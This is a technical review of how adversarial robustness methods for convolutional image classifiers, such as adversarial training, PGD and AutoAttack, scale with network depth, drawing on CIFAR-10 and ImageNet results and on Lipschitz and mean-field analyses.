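# How adversarial robustness methods scale with network depth in convolutional networks

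## Depth, residual networks and the measurement of robustness

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a sequence of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, per filter. The numbers inside the filters are the network's weights, which are set by training. Such networks classify ordinary photographs very accurately, but someone who knows the weights can usually make the network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, and often test them on small networks first because those train quickly. Networks used in practice have dozens of layers or more, and when a defence is published, researchers often don't know how much of its benefit remains in a deep network.

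### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start their definition from an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as class $y$. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network puts it in any other class and if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

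The left side is the largest change to any single number in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Most of the experiments on depth use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in all, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

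An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example within the limit. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

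$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and labels. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand that attack. In practice, each training step generates adversarial examples for a batch of images, then updates the weights on those examples instead of the originals.

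Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x'_k = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x'_{k-1}, y))\big).$$

The image after $k$ steps is $x'_k$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each of the 3,072 values. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and a limit of 8/255, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps, and the remaining steps revise the directions of the others. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within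 the limit.

Measured robustness depends on the number of steps in the attack. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports a clean accuracy of 87.3% for its best CIFAR-10 network. The network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These results have long been surpassed, but they show why a robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and its number of steps.

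### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and some to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the network then assigns nearly all its probability to one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with roughly this problem. Its gradients vanished for almost every input value, and dividing its scores by a constant let PGD find many more adversarial examples. When a defence's gradients mislead attacks in this way, the problem is called gradient masking.

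Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built on a ratio of scores,

$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the other classes, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. (AutoAttack runs a variant of this loss that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all, only the network's outputs.

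Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack then became a standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with it, held more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used the leaderboard as a testbed, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark. However, many of the experiments on depth report only accuracy under PGD, and the two attacks can give different results. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of one wide residual network as 53.1% under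 twenty-step PGD and 49.2% under AutoAttack.

### From LeNet to wide residual networks

The depth of a network is the number of weighted layers between its input and output. Its width is the number of channels in each convolutional layer.

LeNet, a design from AT&T Bell Laboratories for reading handwritten characters, is a shallow network. The version that Shen, Chen and Wang (2020) used for their defence in *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* has five weight layers, made up of two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It also has two pooling layers, which shrink the grid and have no weights.

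The VGG networks extended the same plain stack of layers. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained networks with 11 to 19 weight layers, using 3 × 3 filters almost throughout and increasing the width within each network from 64 to 512 channels. Classification error fell with depth and levelled off at 19 layers.

Stacking more plain layers eventually made things worse, and overfitting was not the cause. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on the CIFAR-10 training images. This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution. He and colleagues therefore built it in. A residual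 block computes

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F$ is a short stack of convolutional layers, usually two or three, and the added $x$ travels along a shortcut. If the block has nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of the plain network from 27.9% to 28.5% and lowered that of the residual network (ResNet) from 27.9% to 25.0%. Residual networks with 152 layers followed in the same paper.

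In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argued that networks had become too deep and thin, and multiplied the number of channels instead. Their wide residual networks (WRNs) became the usual test bed for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In the name WRN-d-k, $d$ is the depth and $k$ is the widening factor. A WRN has three stages, each a group of consecutive blocks that work at the same image resolution. With $b$ blocks per stage, the depth is $6b + 4$ (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019).

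WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks with two convolutions each, which makes 30 layers, and four others. One of the four is the convolution that receives the image. The remaining three are most plausibly the 1 × 1 convolutions on the shortcuts where each stage begins, since the number of channels changes there and a plain addition would not fit. The count leaves out the final classification layer. (A table caption in Huang and colleagues omits the factor of two convolutions per block, which would give 19 layers instead of 34.)

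### What another block adds

A 3 × 3 convolution with $C$ input and $C$ output channels has $9C^2$ weights and applies each one once at every position of the grid. For WRN-34-10, this gives the following figures for a typical convolution in each stage.

| Stage | Resolution | Channels | Weights per convolution | Multiplications per convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 0.23 million | 236 million |
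| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 0.92 million | 236 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 3.69 million | 236 million |

The last column does not vary because He and colleagues doubled the number of channels whenever the resolution halved, to keep the computation per layer constant. A block in the last stage therefore uses as much computation as one in the first but has sixteen times as many weights. About three-quarters of the network's roughly 46 million weights are in the last stage.

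Adding blocks to a network also adds parameters and computation. One extra block in every stage turns WRN-34-10 into WRN-40-10, which has about a fifth more parameters and needs about a fifth more computation. Zagoruyko and Komodakis state that the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of blocks and quadratically with the widening factor $k$. At $k = 8$, their networks had 11.0 million parameters with 16 layers, 17.2 million with 22 and 35.7 million with 40. Adversarial training multiplies the computation, since ten-step PGD needs ten forward and backward passes through the network before the one that updates the weights.

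An experimenter can hold the number of parameters fixed by making the deeper network narrower, but then width changes together with depth. WRN-40-4 and a thin residual network with 1,001 layers have similar numbers of parameters, 8.9 and 10.2 million, but differ greatly in depth and width. A comparison between LeNet and a WRN controls even less, because depth, width, shortcuts and normalisation all change at once. Clean accuracy changes too. Shen and colleagues' ordinary LeNet classified 63.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for WRN-28-10 in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's tests. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robustly classified.

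### Robust accuracy and gain

Two questions about depth are easy to run together. One fixes a training method and asks how robust accuracy $R$ changes with depth $d$. The other asks how much a particular defence adds at each depth. The quantity for that is the gain,

$$G(d) = R_{\text{with}}(d) - R_{\text{without}}(d),$$

the robust accuracy of a network with the defence minus that of the same network without it, in percentage points. Whether a defence "carries over" to deep networks is a question about $G$.

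A defended network's robust accuracy and the gain from the defence can move in opposite directions as depth increases. In an invented example, a defence raises robust accuracy from 40% to 48% in a 10-layer network and from 50% to 52% in a 34-layer one. A paper that reported only the defended networks' scores would make the defence appear more effective with depth. Yet the gain has dropped from 8 points to 2, and most of the improvement came from the deeper network itself. Depth can also lower the defended and undefended scores equally, leaving the gain unchanged.

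The measured gain in robustness depends on the baseline and the attack as much as on network depth. Shen and colleagues' defence changes the training loss to reshape the convolutional weights. It raised LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 16.7% with ordinary training to 37.1%, a gain of 20.4 points. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the networks trained with and without the defence both scored zero, so there was no gain. Shen and colleagues left more complicated networks to future work, so their result gives $G$ at only one small depth.

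Gains are much smaller when the baseline already uses adversarial training. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the 34-layer WRN-34-12, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss, beat the standard version by 2.7 points under AutoAttack. They remarked that an improvement of 1 to 2 points under AutoAttack was by then enough to justify proposing a new defence. A modest change with depth or a flaw in the measurement could erase a gain that small.

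There are three competing views of depth in the literature. The first is that robust learning needs deeper networks, because a boundary that keeps the whole neighbourhood of every image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues made this argument for capacity in general, and later work tested depth itself on ImageNet. The second is that depth amplifies perturbations, because each layer can magnify the change that reaches it and these factors multiply across layers. Huang and colleagues supplied much of the evidence for the third, which is that the placement of layers matters more than their number, so the same block may help in an early stage and do harm in the last.

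All three claims concern $R(d)$, mostly under adversarial training. Predicting $G(d)$ from any of them also requires a premise about how the defence interacts with depth. For instance, if deeper networks are more robust anyway, a defence may have less to add, or it may have more capacity to work with.

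## The view that robust learning needs deeper networks

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust boundaries are more complicated than ordinary ones, and illustrated this with points in a plane that a straight line separates easily. Allowing each point to be perturbed up to a limit turns it into a small square, and the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all has to bend. If they are right, a network can be large enough for clean images but too small for their adversarial versions. It then underfits, meaning it cannot reach a low loss even on its training data.

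Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They started with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then kept doubling the number of filters and units. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. Neither experiment changed the number of layers, so the results support a need for capacity, and adding depth is only one way to provide it.

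*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes even the claim that capacity improves robustness. It tested wider versions of a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. These resisted gradient-based attacks better but did no better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the paper concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. This objection is weaker for adversarially trained networks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss against their wide CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% they measured with the usual loss.

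### Depth on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested the effect of depth directly by adding residual blocks to ResNet-152, up to 638 layers. They trained each network on ImageNet, using only adversarial examples from a 30-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. For the final test, they used a 2,000-step PGD attack.

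| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10 steps | Robust accuracy, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With ordinary training on clean images, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the curve was nearly flat beyond 200 layers. Robust accuracy kept rising up to 638 layers, though more slowly. The first 48 extra layers added 1.6 points and the last 120 added 0.5. (The figures above come from the paper's appendix. Its main text puts the clean accuracy of ResNet-638 at 68.7%, and it is unclear why the two differ.)

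The adversarially trained networks also became more accurate on clean images, by 5.1 points from the shallowest to the deepest. This fits the underfitting account well, because layers that hardly helped ordinary training improved adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. But it also means that robustness barely changed when measured only on the images that each network classified correctly without an attack. ResNet-152 withstood the attack on about 68% of those images, and ResNet-638 on about 69%.

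All five networks used a correction to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel by its mean and variance. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses running averages collected during training. After ordinary training the two are usually close, but Xie and Yuille found that some of the variances still differed after adversarial training. They therefore switched to the running averages for the last ten passes through the training data, which raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 from 39.2% to 42.2%, a larger gain than doubling its depth gave. They also left clean images out of training, because mixing them with adversarial ones disrupted the same statistics and lowered ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 18.3 points. Since they made both changes at every depth, neither change can explain the differences in the table,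 but they reported no results for deeper networks without the correction.

Other training settings mattered about as much as depth. Halving the batch size raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 43.8% for ResNet-200. Training ResNet-152 against a 30-step attack instead of a 5-step one raised it from 37.8% to 42.2%, for roughly five times the computation. That 4.4-point gain is close to the 4.5 points gained by going from 152 to 638 layers, which took roughly four times the computation. The series also has only one result per depth, with no estimate of the variation between repeated runs.

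### Targeted attacks

The attack in these experiments was targeted. For each test image, Xie and Yuille picked one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and used PGD to try to make the network predict that class. Most robustness tests are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success, and the attack can succeed with whichever one needs the smallest change to the image. A random target will usually be less similar to the true class and need a larger change. For example, a photograph of one dog breed may need only a tiny change to be classified as another breed, but a much larger one to be classified as a fire engine.

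The random-target attack used here tries to push each image toward one wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any of the 999 wrong classes. The same network scores higher under a random-target attack, so ResNet-638's 46.7% cannot be compared with an AutoAttack score. Comparisons within the series are still fair because every network faced the same test. The size of the increase might not carry over to an untargeted attack, which would show a smaller benefit if the deeper networks mainly became better at ruling out distant classes.

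Running the attack for 2,000 steps guards against a different error, stopping it too soon. In this setting, a ResNet-152 trained with logit pairing, another defence, fell from 48.8% accuracy at ten steps to 23.0% at 2,000. ResNet-638's lead over ResNet-152 hardly changed with the length of the attack, at 4.8 points after ten steps and 4.5 after 2,000.

### Depth and width on CIFAR-10

The deeper ImageNet networks were also larger, and the series had no wide network of equal size for comparison. Gowal, Qin and colleagues varied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). They used the 8/255 limit and a strong mixture of attacks that included AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. Each cell below gives robust accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 alone, then with 500,000 additional images from a large web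 collection.

| Depth | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 15 | Widening factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

Averaged over the three widths, going from 28 to 46 layers added 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.0 with the additional images. Doubling the widening factor added more, 1.3 and 1.8 points on average. But it required roughly four times as much computation, compared with about 1.75 times for the extra depth, so depth added more points per unit of computation.

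The most closely matched pair in the grid is WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which took about the same time to train. The deeper network was ahead by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 with the additional images. Gowal and colleagues concluded that deeper models "can" perform better for the same number of parameters. The word "can" is justified because WRN-46-10, which has about a fifth fewer parameters than WRN-28-15, was 0.2 points ahead of it on CIFAR-10 alone but 0.4 behind with the additional images. They also trained WRN-28-10 ten times and found a spread of ±0.23 points, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

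The results for their largest networks are even weaker evidence for depth. With an improved training recipe and no additional images, WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-34-20 reached 56.86%. WRN-70-16 is twice as deep, slightly narrower and 44% larger, but its accuracy was only 0.34 points higher.

Underfitting also explains less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With only 50,000 training images, adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, and their robust accuracy on new images peaks before training ends. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights from the peak. Larger networks still did better, but additional images improved WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points, far more than any change of depth or width in the grid did.

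### Data, computation and the current record

The best network that Gowal and colleagues trained, a WRN-70-16, reached a robust accuracy of 65.9%, up from 50.8% for their standard WRN-28-10. About half of this 15.1-point rise came from the extra images. Another 4.4 points came from the training recipe, which combined TRADES with weights averaged over the course of training, a smoother activation function and a different mix of original and extra images. The remaining 3.1 points came from the larger network, which had over seven times as many parameters and was wider as well as deeper. (The split would change somewhat if the improvements were added in another order.)

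Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the effects of size and data into a formula. They adversarially trained eight WRNs, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images from generative models. The loss on attacked test images closely followed

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

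where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $A$ is a constant. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the network and its data should grow at about the same rate. The formula has no term for depth.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. It was a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters and could therefore process about three times as many images. It reached 71.6%. The new network is deeper but half as wide, and the formula attributes its advantage to the extra data rather than the added depth.

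Their best network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.7% after training on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Very little of the 3-point improvement over the old record can come from size. WRN-94-16 has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of related networks, and the fitted formula gives a difference of only about 0.3 points between 267 and 365 million parameters. Most of the improvement must have come from more and better data, which also required more computation: training took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

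In April 2026 this network still led the CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench. A version with an added operator called MeanSparse scored a higher 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operator reduced that to 73.1%. The formula suggests that a much larger network would improve robust accuracy little without far more compute. Accuracy in the formula levels off near 90% even with unlimited parameters and perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed this ceiling to the attack, which sometimes changes an image so that people no longer recognise it as the original class. They estimated that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

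### From larger to deeper

There is strong evidence that larger networks are more robust, but much weaker evidence that depth itself is responsible. The eight networks behind the scaling formula had between 28 and 82 layers and widening factors from 4 to 16, and a single curve in $N$ described them well, which suggests that size matters more than the balance between depth and width. However, no two of the eight had the same number of parameters but different depths, so the term for size could include a modest benefit from depth. The matched pair in the grid of Gowal and colleagues is a more direct test, and there the benefit was less than one point.

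The ImageNet series is the best evidence for this view, and the CIFAR-10 results do not rule out a larger effect on ImageNet. ImageNet is larger and more varied, so it is a reasonable place to look for underfitting, and 46 layers is far fewer than 638. But Xie and Yuille did not compare ResNet-638 with a wider ResNet-152 of the same size, so their results do not show that depth was responsible. A later grid search that changed each stage separately also suggests that overall depth may be too coarse a variable.

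For adversarial training, robust accuracy nearly equals the gain $G(d)$, because an ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy to subtract. When Xie and Yuille kept filters learned on clean images and refitted only the normalisation on adversarial ones, robust accuracy was 0%. If ordinary training gives equally low robust accuracy at every depth, the gain from adversarial training grew from about 42 percentage points at 152 layers to about 47 at 638.

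A defence added to adversarial training is different, because its baseline would have risen by 4.5 points over the same range.

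## The view that depth amplifies perturbations

An extra layer gives a network more capacity, but it can also enlarge a perturbation. The case against depth is that these increases multiply from layer to layer. If every layer of a 34-layer network enlarged a change in its input by only 20%, the change would be almost 500 times larger at the output. This multiplication is easy to express as a mathematical bound but much harder to find in trained networks.

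### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A function $f$ has a constant of at most $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The lengths here are usually Euclidean, so they combine the changes to all the values, whereas the limit in most CIFAR-10 tests applies to each value separately. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74.

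Suppose that two consecutive layers have constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The first layer turns a change of length $\delta$ into one of at most $L_1\delta$, and the second turns that into at most $L_2L_1\delta$. Repeating the step for $n$ layers gives

$$L(f_n \circ \dots \circ f_1) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} L_j .$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero, has a constant of 1, so it does not change the product of the layers' constants.

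Huang and colleagues worked out a version of this bound for networks with random weights. If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

If every layer has the same width $h$ and the weights have variance $2/h$, as in He initialisation, a common starting point for ReLU networks, then each factor is $2\sqrt{h}\cdot\sqrt{2/h} = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, whatever the width. Multiplying the factors for 34 layers gives $2^{51}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that wider networks also have a larger bound holds only if the variance of the weights stays the same as the network widens, and He initialisation lowers it.

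Their version for convolutions has the factor $(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}} + (m_j - k_j + 1)\sqrt{W_j})\,\sigma_j$, where $m_j$ is the resolution, $k_j$ the filter size and $W_j$ the number of channels. With He initialisation, a typical convolution in WRN-34-10 contributes a factor of about 29 in the first stage and 6.6 in the last. This bound is even looser because it depends on the full size of the layer's input and output, although each output depends only on a 3 × 3 patch. It also implies that an extra layer does more harm in the first stage than in the last, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they trained such networks.

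A bound of $2 \times 10^{15}$ guarantees almost no robustness. To change the network's decision, a perturbation has to close the gap between the two highest class scores. With a gap of 10, the bound rules out misclassification only for perturbations shorter than about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, while changing a single colour value by one level out of 255 is a perturbation of length 0.004. The true constant could be anywhere below the bound, so the bound doesn't show whether depth is disastrous or harmless.

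The true growth is probably much smaller. The product assumes that the change leaving each layer points exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and it doesn't account for ReLU switching off about half of the units. In a random network with weights of variance $2/h$, the weight matrix doubles the squared length of a typical change and ReLU then halves it. The typical factor per layer is therefore about 1, while the bound allows 2.83 for the same weights.

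Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not determine how robust a network is, because rescaling all the class scores changes the constant without changing any decision. Robustness depends on the constant relative to the gap between scores. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes a conjecture that a network which fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant, unless it has many more parameters than training points. If the conjecture is true, adding layers could lower the smallest constant that training can reach, because it adds parameters, even while it raises the product bound.

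### Residual blocks

A residual block computes $x + F(x)$. If its branch $F$ has constant $c$, then

$$\|x + F(x) - x' - F(x')\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|F(x) - F(x')\| \le (1 + c)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same result from a general theorem about networks with branching paths. For $n$ consecutive blocks, the bound is $(1+c)^n$. WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks, and the table compares it with a hypothetical network ten times as deep.

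| Branch constant $c$ | Bound for 15 blocks | Bound for 150 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (two layers at 2.83 each) | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{143}$ |
| 1 | 32,768 | $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 million |
| $1/n$ | 2.63 | 2.71 |

With a fixed $c$, the bound still grows exponentially with depth. With $c = 1/n$, it stays below $e \approx 2.72$ at any depth. More generally, if the branches have different constants $c_i$, the bound is at most $e^{\sum c_i}$, which depends on the number of blocks only through the sum of their constants. Ten times as many blocks, each with a constant a tenth as large, give about the same bound, so the scale of the branches matters as much as depth.

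The shortcut itself does not reduce amplification. With $c = 8$, the bound for 15 blocks is about six times what it would be for the same layers without shortcuts. Shortcuts help because they carry the image's information forward, which lets the branches stay small. A plain layer has to pass everything on itself. (Where a WRN has a 1 × 1 convolution on the shortcut, the constant of that convolution replaces the 1.)

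Ordinary training does not enforce $c = 1/n$. Some designs use layers whose Lipschitz constant is one by construction, although *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (2025) describes residual networks as especially difficult to constrain. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a looser method, randomly skipping residual branches during training at a rate that depends on their depth. The paper reports better robustness at the same clean accuracy, and its local estimates suggest that training regularised the deeper layers. It leaves formally checking the whole network's bound as an open problem.

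### Error amplification

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured what happened inside Inception V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, rather than bounding what could happen. In front of the classifier they placed a denoiser, a second network meant to remove adversarial noise from the image. They first trained it to match the clean image pixel by pixel. On images attacked with a limit of 16/255, the denoiser removed more than 60% of the noise, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

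To find out why, they compared the activations of the classifier for a clean image $x$ and a changed image $x_p$ at every layer $l$:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|} .$$

Averaged over 30 images, the noise that the denoiser missed grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the level for images that had not been denoised and far above the level for random noise. Liao and colleagues called this error amplification. When they trained the denoiser to match the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels, accuracy rose to 69.2%.

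The images from this better denoiser contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images, so the direction of a perturbation mattered more than its size. Random noise also did not grow comparably as it passed through the same layers. The layers therefore did not magnify all perturbations equally.

The experiment tested one classifier at one depth, so it doesn't show that a deeper network amplifies perturbations more. Liao and colleagues generated the attacks without using the denoiser, so the 69.2% doesn't measure robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name for these attacks than "white-box".

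### Dependence on the initial weights

Whether depth helps or harms in theory can come down to the variance of the initial weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analysed average robustness instead of the worst case. They took a random perturbation within a distance $\epsilon$ of an image, used the network's gradient to estimate the change in output, and averaged over images, perturbations and initial weights. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $m$, their bound on this average, divided by $\epsilon$, contains the factor

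$$\gamma^{L-2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2/m}},$$

where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the hidden layers' weights.

He initialisation gives $\gamma = 1$, so the factor disappears. LeCun initialisation, with variance $1/m$, gives $\gamma \approx 0.71$, which shrinks the bound by a factor of about 65,000 over 34 layers. Any variance above $2/m$ makes the bound grow exponentially with depth.

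What remains under He initialisation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}},$$

with $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs. In a network that is narrow compared with $L^3$, the first term dominates, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about 2.83. Under Huang and colleagues' bound, a single extra layer does that. In a network much wider than $L^3$, the first term vanishes and depth stops mattering, but for 34 layers $L^3$ is already 39,304. Zhu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers. As their theory predicted, the average change in output rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation.

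The apparent benefit of LeCun initialisation may be only a matter of scale. The network in this theory has no bias terms, so multiplying a layer's weights by 0.71 multiplies every class score by 0.71. Before training, a He network and a LeCun network built from the same random numbers would classify every image identically and have the same adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues mention that LeCun's smaller weights also halve the signal's energy at every layer, which makes deep LeCun networks hard to train.

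Their results on depth also cover only "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. Adversarial training may well move them further.

### Adversarial training with and without shortcuts

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, asked what adversarial training does to the scale of the weights. Mean-field theory describes a very wide random network by its statistics instead of following individual weights. Their adversarial loss is the largest change in output that a perturbation within the limit can cause. For ReLU networks of width $N$ whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, their bound on this loss grows with depth as $\omega^{L/2}$, where

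$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2 \ \text{ without shortcuts}, \qquad \omega = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2 \ \text{ with them}.$$

Under He initialisation, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, so a plain network has $\omega = 1$ and its bound does not grow with depth. This agrees with the typical factor of 1 per layer. With shortcuts, $\omega = 2$, and the bound grows by a factor of $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, over 34 layers. So shortcuts also have no advantage in amplification in the mean-field calculation unless the initial weights are small.

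The advantage of residual networks appears during training. Kumano and colleagues showed that minimising the adversarial loss steadily reduces the variance of the weights. In a plain network, the squared length of the gradient changes by a factor of $(\sigma_w^2/2)^L$ by the time it reaches the first layer. If the variance falls by 10%, less than 3% of the squared length remains after 34 layers, and the early layers almost stop learning. A shortcut carries the gradient past the layers without shrinking it. Kumano and colleagues concluded that deep plain networks can become untrainable under adversarial training even with careful initialisation, whereas residual networks remain trainable.

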